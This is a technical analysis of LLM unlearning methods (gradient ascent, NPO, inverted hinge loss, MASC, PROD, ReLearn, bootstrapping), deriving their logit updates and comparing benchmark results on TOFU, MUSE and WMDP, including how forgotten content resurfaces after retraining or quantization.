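Each figure comes from a single run. The same losses did less damage and came closer to the retrained model when they acted on earlier layers, so changing the late layers was not the least damaging option for the retain set. GradDiff's forget quality remained very poor, which suggests that choosing the right layer is not enough if the loss is bad.

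### Testing the cost directly

None of these experiments compares the training effort and side effects of raising competitors with those of lowering targets at the same level of forgetting. A simple first test would train only the output head in one run, everything except the head in another, and the whole model in a third. All three runs would stop at the same average margin, and we could then compare their squared weight change, number of steps and retain loss.

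If raising rows in the head satisfies the loss with less weight change than other routes, freezing the head should make the required weight change larger. The difference should be greater for GA than for NPO, because Wang and colleagues found a large effect through the head only under GA. Freezing can't reduce the smallest possible weight change, since it only removes options. If the run with the frozen head ended closer to the original model, gradient descent could not have found the smallest weight change when training the full model.

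GA can work without changing the head. *UPCORE* (2025) trained only a low-rank correction to the feed-forward weights of layer 7. For GA, the correction had rank one, so it could move each trained matrix's output along only one direction, by an amount that depended on the input. This resembles a shared boost that depends on the prompt, but it acts in the middle of the model. NPO used rank four and needed many more epochs to lower its ROUGE score on the forget set.

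Changing the loss can also remove the benefit of raising competitors. Sondej and Yang tried a loss that lowers only the target's logit and stops at zero. Raising competitors can't reduce this loss, yet it was better than GA's loss at preventing models from recalling hazardous answers, so forgetting doesn't depend on raising competitors. The models could still recognise those answers in multiple-choice questions. A model can also reduce the new loss without changing any probabilities, by lowering every logit by the same amount.

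Another test, based on the scaling argument, would hold the number of forget positions at 1,000 and vary the number of distinct targets from 10 to 1,000. The squared change in the head should grow roughly in proportion to the number of targets if training lowers each target separately, and stay about the same if it boosts one shared competitor. Running the test with both plain gradient descent and AdamW would show how much the optimizer matters.

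The grafting experiment would also work on unlearned models. If an unlearned model's intermediate hidden states still make the oracle produce the forgotten answer, the model still computes that answer internally and has only stopped outputting it.

The most direct test of how far the weights must move requires no training. It adds a multiple of the average forget hidden state to the original model's row for "at", increasing the multiple until "at" leads at every forget position. A second version adds only the part of that average that retain prompts lack. If these edited models are much closer to the original than a GA model with the same margin, then a smaller weight change can produce that margin and GA does not reach it.

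## Methods that choose where the probability goes

GA and NPO don't specify where the lost probability goes. If this causes their damage, a loss that controls the destination should do less harm for the same amount of forgetting. Several methods try to do this, but they often change other things too, such as when training stops or which tokens it affects, so a better score doesn't always come from a better destination. All the formulas below are for direct steps on the logits at one position, with step size $\eta$.

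### Naming the runner-up

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, object that GA raises every other token in the vocabulary when a few sensible replacements would do. Their inverted hinge loss names one recipient, the most likely competitor $v^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IHL}} = 1 + p_y - p_{v^*}.$$

A step on this loss changes the logits by

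$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,p_y(1 - p_y + p_{v^*}), \qquad \Delta z_{v^*} = +\eta\,p_{v^*}(1 + p_y - p_{v^*}), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,p_v(p_y - p_{v^*}).$$

The last expression applies to all other tokens, which rise slightly while the target leads and fall once the runner-up has overtaken it. (The paper prints an extra −1 in the derivative for these tokens. This must be a misprint, because the changes have to sum to zero, and the paper's own text describes the tokens as falling after the switch.)

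GA raises every competing token in proportion to its probability, so a token with a probability of one in 100,000 barely rises. This makes the objection that GA raises every competitor weaker than it sounds. In the Montenegro example, the logit of "Romance" rises by 0.71 under GA for each unit that the logit of "Historical" falls, compared with 0.84 under the inverted hinge loss. The inverted hinge loss therefore strengthens the squeezing effect. It reaches its minimum of zero only when the runner-up has all the probability.

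Under the new loss, each token's logit update is multiplied by that token's own probability, so the updates to the target's logit shrink as the target becomes less likely. When the target has probability 0.01 and the runner-up has 0.70, a step lowers the target's logit by $0.017\eta$, compared with $0.99\eta$ under GA.

Cha and colleagues tested the inverted hinge loss by making GPT-Neo-125M forget 32 memorised sequences. When they used GA with a retain loss and LoRA, the model did not forget enough in 20 epochs, and training it longer or faster damaged its reasoning and dialogue. The inverted hinge loss was more stable but needed many updates when combined with LoRA. They therefore initialised the LoRA matrices from the weights that mattered most for the forget data. With this initialisation, the method was competitive with full fine-tuning on nine classification tasks, four dialogue tasks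 and general perplexity.

The special starting weights make it hard to tell how much the choice of recipient helped. A fairer test would compare the loss with one that minimizes $p_y$ itself. The gradient of that loss also shrinks as $p_y$ approaches zero, but the loss doesn't specify which tokens receive the probability.

### Stopping at a margin

Margin self-correction (MASC), the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, compares the target with a set $S$ of its $k$ most likely competitors. Its restricted margin is

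$$m = \beta z_y - \log\sum_{v\in S} e^{\beta z_v}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the log-odds of the target against the whole set. The loss at each position is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; m - \tau + b)}{b}, \qquad \tau = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the largest share the target may have within the group and $b$ is a small safety buffer. As long as the loss is above zero, a step makes the changes

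$$\Delta z_y = -\frac{\eta\beta}{b}, \qquad \Delta z_v = +\frac{\eta\beta}{b}\,w_v \quad (v\in S),$$

where $w_v$ is the competitor's softmax weight within the set. Tokens outside the set get no direct push. With $\beta = 1$ and a set that holds nearly all the competing probability, these changes have exactly the same direction as GA's. MASC therefore sends probability to the same recipients. It differs from GA in that its push has a constant size and then stops.

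The method also stops early. The TOFU runs used $k = 10$, $\rho = 0.70$ and $b = 0.25$, so the push at a position ends when the target's share of the group falls to about 0.645, while the target is still the model's most probable token. The share can fall well below this, because the weights are shared and a push at one position also affects others. The run ends when at most 47.5% of the tokens in a small sample of forget answers have a share above 0.70.

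The rule comes with a bound on the probability of reproducing an answer word for word. If an answer of 40 tokens meets the condition at 21 of them, its probability is at most $0.7^{21}$, or about 0.0006. But the rule averages over the sampled answers, so any one answer may not meet the condition. The researchers also note that the bound doesn't cover rewordings.

The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B with 10% of the TOFU authors to be forgotten.

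| | ROUGE-L, forget set | Probability, forget set | General usefulness | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.63 | |
| Retrained | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.61 | |
| GradDiff | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 907 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 983 |
| SimNPO | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 542 |
| MASC | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 88 |

MASC kept the model most useful and took a fraction of the time. Its ROUGE-L score varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.14). Its p-value on the forget-quality test was only $3 \times 10^{-7}$, so the model was still easy to tell from a retrained one, although the other methods did far worse.

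MASC moves the logits in nearly the same direction as GA, so these results suggest that GA's damage depends largely on how far it moves them. The KL penalty on retain data can't be the whole explanation, since NPO had one too. LoRA doesn't explain the result either, because full fine-tuning with MASC gave similar scores.

The stopping point is sensitive to the size of the comparison set, though. Enlarging the set from 10 tokens to 1,000 made the margin easier to satisfy, so training stopped at step 74 instead of step 82, and ROUGE-L on the forget set was 0.64 instead of 0.30. MASC also did much more damage on MUSE News, a benchmark of memorised BBC articles, than on TOFU. The model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 54.9 to 23.1 on MUSE News.

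### Lowering only the target

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, blame part of NPO's damage on the rise of other logits. They first use GPT-4 or a smaller language model to pick out the words that carry the unwanted information, such as a city of birth. They then replace NPO with a logit preference loss on those words alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LPL}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta D}\big), \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i^{\mathrm{ref}} - z_i\big).$$

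Here $z_i$ is the current logit of the $i$-th unwanted token, $z_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its logit in the original model, and $n$ is the number of unwanted tokens in the answer. The direct step is

$$\Delta z_i = -\frac{2\eta}{n\,(1 + e^{\beta D})}, \qquad \Delta z_v = 0 \ \text{ for every competitor.}$$

The update weakens as the average logit falls, much as NPO's does. Because the competing tokens' logits don't change, the ratios between their probabilities stay the same, which is what Zhai and colleagues expected from GA.

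In a real model, the competing tokens' logits still change a little because the hidden state changes too. This could be useful if it lowers the logits of the target's synonyms. The loss has the same loophole as Sondej and Yang's target-only loss, since lowering every logit by the same amount satisfies it.

The experiments nearly isolate the effect of the competing logits. When the model was trained to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, ordinary NPO reduced its usefulness from 0.76 to 0.11. Restricting NPO to the unwanted words still reduced usefulness by 74%, and the model got worse at predicting the other words in the forget answers. Adding an ordinary training loss on those other words slowed the decline.

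Zhou and colleagues then kept the word selection and the extra training loss, but replaced NPO with the logit preference loss. Forget quality was comparable, the model stayed much more useful, and its distributions stayed closer to the original's on both forget and retain data. This is fairly good evidence that raising the probability of competing tokens causes some of the damage, but it isn't conclusive because the two losses also fade at different rates.

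### Training towards a chosen distribution

A loss can also specify the whole distribution. If the model trains towards a goal $q$ with the usual cross-entropy loss, every logit changes by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(q_v - p_v).$$

When a method trains the model toward a chosen target distribution, the updates shrink to zero as the model reaches it, and they lower the probability of any competing token that has gained too much. Neither GA nor NPO makes this correction.

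PROD, the method in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, takes this approach because unlearning can easily damage a model's ability to write code. When its developers applied existing methods to copyrighted code, forgetting reached about 90%, but the models lost more than 60% of their coding ability. Some refused to write code, some wrote code with broken syntax, and others repeated line breaks or a formatting marker from their training data.

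PROD builds its goal distribution from the original model's output by removing the forget token's probability and preserving the structure of the rest. In its simplest form, this is the proportional distribution that Zhai and colleagues expected GA to produce, calculated once from the original model. For the likely-target distribution used earlier (0.60 for the target, then 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01), the four competitors would get 0.625, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.025. If the probability of A, the top competitor, rose to 0.70, PROD's next step would lower A's logit by $0.075\eta$, whereas GA would raise it by $0.70\eta$.

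This restoring force depends on keeping the goal fixed, which would help explain why PROD's output tended to collapse to the most frequent token when the researchers recalculated the goal during training. A moving goal of this form gives the same step as *CE-U*, which points in the same direction as GA's. If A gets ahead, the goal moves with it and nothing pulls A back. The collapse is good evidence for the feedback account of repetition, since the fixed and recalculated goals used the same loss and differed only in their source. The *CE-U* step doesn't explain the whole collapse, because the step shrinks as $p_y$ falls. If the method also discards unlikely tokens each time it recalculates the goal, that would sharpen the distribution further.

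PROD, which has a fixed goal, had the best balance of forgetting and coding ability on three tasks involving copyrighted code, insecure code and outdated programming interfaces. It outperformed the other methods in four model families.

Logit demotion is a milder version of the same idea. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* describes two examples. UNDIAL lowers the target's logit in a copy of the model's output and trains the model to match the result, so the target becomes less likely but its probability need not fall to zero. Unilogit builds its goal from the current model and sets the target's logit to give it the probability it would have if all tokens were equally likely. Because this goal changes as the model trains, Unilogit could in principle suffer from the same feedback as PROD, whose goal also moves.

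Demotion and PROD both preserve the odds between competitors, whether or not those odds are desirable. PALU, proposed by Zhai and colleagues, changes the odds by flattening only the $k$ highest logits, where $k$ is small, and only at the beginning of the sensitive text. With $k = 10$, the target would keep at most about a tenth of the probability, and no runner-up could dominate. The choice of $k$ matters, though, because if only three genres make sense after "in the genre of", flattening the top ten makes seven unsuitable tokens as likely as the suitable ones.

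Restricting the loss to the beginning of the sensitive text limits the damage, because a model that doesn't generate the beginning can't go on to generate the rest. But anyone who already knows the first token could supply it and let the model continue.

### Substitute answers

*ReLearn* replaces the downward push with ordinary training on new answers. Another language model rewrites the forget questions and supplies vague or harmless answers without the private details, and the model trains on these together with data it should retain. If $s$ is the next token of a substitute answer, the step is

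$$\Delta z_s = +\eta\,(1-p_s), \qquad \Delta z_v = -\eta\,p_v \quad (v\neq s).$$

Training the model to predict a substitute token works like a gradient-ascent step in reverse. The most likely alternative to the substitute falls the most, whether it is the secret or a close synonym. The gradient shrinks as the model learns the substitute, so training doesn't keep concentrating probability on an arbitrary word.

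On KnowUnDo, *ReLearn* forgets somewhat less than GA and NPO with a retain loss, which both reach near-total forgetting, but it retains much more of the other knowledge and answers fluently. This is consistent with the idea that moving probability to sensible tokens prevents gibberish. But *ReLearn* also trains on more varied questions than GA does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing where the probability goes.

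Training on a substitute answer can leave the secret available through the original wording. If the substitute answer about Montenegro says that she writes in several styles, the model is not trained on what should follow "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of". Shared weights may also lower the probability of "Historical" there, but the loss does not require it. NPO trains on the original wording, but it can leave the secret available through a rewording.

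### Unlearning the model's own alternatives

Li and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their finding that likely rewordings gain probability first. They propose lowering the alternatives as well as the target, an approach they call bootstrapping. Its token-level version, BS-T, replaces the single forget token with a mixture:

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda\,q, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BS\text{-}T}} = \sum_v t_v \log p_v,$$

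where $e_y$ is one at the target and zero elsewhere, and $q$ is the model's current distribution restricted to its $k$ most likely tokens and rescaled to sum to one. Training treats $q$ as a constant within each step. Differentiating the loss gives $t_v - p_v$, so a competitor's logit changes by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(p_v - \lambda q_v).$$

The second term is the intended correction, since it subtracts from the rise that GA would give a likely competitor.

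The paper's Theorem 5.2 has a sign error, which doesn't affect the step above. The theorem defines the residuals for GA and BS-T as $p - e_y$ and $p - t$, which differ by $-\lambda q_v$ for a competing token $v$. The proof in the appendix derives this minus sign but then restates the result with a plus. The plus would be correct for the gradients of the losses that GA and BS-T actually minimise, which are these residuals with their signs reversed.

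A more serious problem is the size of the correction. Let $M$ be the total probability of the top $k$ tokens. If no temperature smooths or sharpens $q$, then $q_v = p_v/M$, and the step for a competitor in the top $k$ is

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,p_v\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{M}\Big).$$

The competitor falls only if $M$ is smaller than $\lambda$. On TOFU, the best settings were $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, so the ten most likely tokens would need to hold less than 20% of the probability. A model that has memorised the forget answers usually puts nearly all its probability on those ten. With $M$ close to one, the whole update becomes

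$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-\lambda)(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,(1-\lambda)\,p_v,$$

which is GA multiplied by 0.8. The likely competitors still rise, and they still rise in proportion to their probabilities.

The next table compares the methods after A has become the most likely token, with $\eta = 1$. The target has probability 0.01, and the four competitors have 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.02. The fixed goal comes from the likely-target distribution.

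| | Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | −0.99 | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| BS-T, $\lambda = 0.2$, no temperature | −0.79 | +0.56 | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Inverted hinge | −0.02 | +0.22 | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| MASC, TOFU settings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed goal | −0.01 | −0.08 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Moving goal | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.00 | +0.00 | +0.00 |

Only the fixed goal lowers A. BS-T, which aims to counter the squeezing effect, is the closest to GA.

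Yet BS-T clearly did better than GradDiff, which is GA with a retain loss. The table shows results for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors. The forgetting score combines four measures, the usefulness score combines general performance and fluency, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the forgetting and usefulness scores. Higher scores are better.

| | Forgetting, 8B | Usefulness, 8B | Combined, 1B | Combined, 3B | Combined, 8B |
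|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| BS-T | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| BS-S | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Retrained | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Multiplying GA's part of the update by 0.8 can't easily explain an improvement from 0.50 to 0.63. Apart from overall scale, it is the same as giving the retain loss 1.25 times as much weight, and Li and colleagues had already tried retain weights from 0.5 to 10 for GradDiff. AdamW largely cancels the change in scale.

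Temperature is one possible explanation. The method allows for one, but the listed settings don't include a value for BS-T. A temperature above one flattens $q$, with a surprising effect on the target, whose step is

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,\big[(1-p_y) - \lambda(1-q_y)\big].$$

With a temperature of 2 and nine equally likely competitors in the top ten, this becomes positive when the target's probability is above 0.90. BS-T would then reinforce the tokens that the model predicts most confidently, many of which are ordinary grammar, and unlearn only the less certain ones. That could preserve fluency, but it would do so by selecting tokens, not by preventing squeezing. At any temperature, $\lambda q_v$ is at most 0.2, so BS-T keeps raising any competitor whose probability is higher than that.

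The search for settings may also have contributed. It covered 25 combinations of $\lambda$ and $k$ for BS-T and seven retain weights for GradDiff, and it selected among them using the same kind of combined score as the table. This matters more for the comparison with NPO, where BS-T's lead is at most 0.01. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, BS-T scored higher than NPO on the 8B model (0.58 against 0.53) but lower on the 3B model (0.55 against 0.57).

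### Sampling whole answers

The sequence-level version, BS-S, samples several answers to each forget question from the model during training and unlearns those too. On TOFU, the best setting that was practical to run drew four answers per question and gave them 60% of the weight. This addresses a gap in NPO. If the model answers "She mainly writes in English", BS-S lowers the probability of "English" after that wording, which the original forget set doesn't cover.

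The benefit depends on how the method samples. Take an answer of one token, drawn from a distribution $s$, and unlearn it with GA. Averaged over many samples, the combined step for a competitor is

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(p_v - \lambda s_v),$$

which is BS-T's step with $s$ in place of $q$. If the samples come from the model's unmodified distribution, then $s = p$, and the step is again GA multiplied by $1-\lambda$. The sampled answers push in directions that cancel on average. To push down the likeliest answers in particular, the sampler must pick them more often than the model's own probabilities would, for example by using a temperature below one. Li and colleagues do describe sampling confident answers with a controlled temperature, so BS-S can have the intended effect. With $\lambda = 0.6$, it can lower a competitor whose probability is up to 0.6.

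BS-S had the best combined score among the unlearning methods in all nine TOFU comparisons, but the sampled answers it adds contributed little. On the 8B model with 10% of the authors to be forgotten, adding sampled answers raised GradDiff from 0.50 to 0.52, WGA from 0.52 to 0.54 and BS-T from 0.63 to 0.64, and left NPO at 0.63. Most of BS-S's advantage over GradDiff therefore comes from the BS-T loss, the part the formulas explain least well.

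Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On WMDP, BS-S reduced the biology score to 26% and kept MMLU at 54%, ten points above NPO and one below RMU. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, BS-S reduced the score for knowledge the model was meant to forget to zero, compared with 0.30 for a retrained model, but the score for knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 0.69 to 0.39.

The most direct support comes from the log-probabilities of likely rewordings, which fell steadily along with the target's under both BS-T and BS-S, without the early rise seen under GA and NPO. Something in the training countered the squeezing effect for those answers, although the basic BS-T formula doesn't predict this.

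Ratings by a language model support BS-T and BS-S less than they appear to. Both methods scored higher than the others for "similarity", which Li and colleagues count as an improvement because, according to their conference slides, a lower score means more similar. But in the prompt printed in the paper, 5 means identical meaning, so a high score could mean the opposite of what they intended.

The printed answers show what replaced the secrets. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the BS-T model answered with the Taiwanese dialect instead of English. The BS-S model also left out "English", but its answer degenerated into phrases such as "translation agony". For the book "The Village That Vanished", both models gave wrong titles that followed the original pattern: "The City That Lights Out" from BS-T and "The Streetpiece That Split" from BS-S.

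### When the runner-up gives the answer away

The inverted hinge loss shifts probability to the runner-up token, while bootstrapping is meant to prevent that shift. Both can be reasonable, because runners-up differ from position to position.

At the start of an answer, the runner-up token often begins a rewording. If the original answer starts with the author's name, the runner-up may be "She", and raising its probability can lead the model to state the same fact in different words. At the token that carries the fact, the runner-up may give a different fact. After the first digits of a phone number, for example, the runner-up is another digit, and choosing it protects the secret. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of whole answers, so their results don't show that the runner-up at the token carrying the fact usually reveals the secret.

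Synonyms remain a danger there too. In the invented distribution from earlier, "Period" and "Romance" both started at 3%. Under the inverted hinge loss, whichever became slightly more probable would take most of the target's probability. Removing the target and rescaling the rest, as PROD's simplest form does, would give "Period" 30%, while the retrained model gave it 3%. A loss that uses only the original model's probabilities can't separate harmless alternatives from revealing ones.

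MASC prints examples of both kinds of replacement. When asked to name the geology author from Karachi (Hina Ameen), the model answered "Aahan Ameerah", which may be partly based on the real surname. When asked to name an author from Astana (Nikolai Abilov), it answered "Eulalie Skat".

Combining the approaches would avoid some of these problems. Zhou and colleagues already separate the words that contain the secret from the rest. A method could leave the opening words alone and, at the crucial token, spread probability over several alternatives that a separate check had found harmless. *ReLearn* does something similar for whole answers, using another model to choose the replacement.

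### Does a better destination mean that the knowledge is gone?

A model can give a fluent wrong answer and still have the right one stored in its weights. The best evidence comes from attempts to recover the right answer, and the results so far suggest that how fluent the wrong answer is has little to do with whether the right one is still stored.

Logit flattening, the clearest case of choosing where the probability goes, spreads the lost probability across the whole vocabulary, so no synonym or repeated word can dominate. But in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, the smallest model trained with logit flattening recovered more text after retraining than the NPO model did.

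MASC did better in a different test. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* rounded the weights of unlearned models to four bits, much as *ReLearn* had done. The table shows how much of the MUSE texts the models then reproduced word for word, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Books, before | Books, after | News, before | News, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO + KL penalty | 0.0 | 49.2 | 6.3 | 39.4 |
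| SimNPO | 0.0 | 71.3 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |

MASC's forgetting clearly survived rounding better, but its choice of recipients may not be the reason, since its direct step has nearly the same direction as GA's. Rounding can erase small weight changes, so an update may survive just because it is larger. Ruling this out would require a test that matches the size of the updates. MASC's score for knowledge of the news articles also rose from 19.4 to 28.8 after rounding, so some information returned.

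PROD was the only method in its comparison that effectively resisted adversarial attacks designed to extract the forgotten code. This shows that a fixed goal can make forgotten content harder to elicit with prompts, but prompts are a weaker test than retraining. Lecture slides from Yonsei University (2026) list several other ways supposedly forgotten content comes back, including questions in another language and fine-tuning on unrelated data.

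There is less evidence for bootstrapping. Its forgetting score includes extraction strength and the probability of a reworded answer, but both are measured on the unlearned model without further training. Neither Li and colleagues nor the MASC researchers retrained their models on a few forget examples.

A useful experiment would apply the inverted hinge loss, a fixed goal and BS-S to the same model, stop each run at the same average margin, and then retrain all three resulting models on the same small part of the forget set. If recovery depended mainly on the margin, the choice of recipient would affect the quality of the answers but not the removal of the knowledge. If the model from one method recovered much less at an equal margin, that method's choice of recipient would be helping to remove the knowledge as well as hide the answer.
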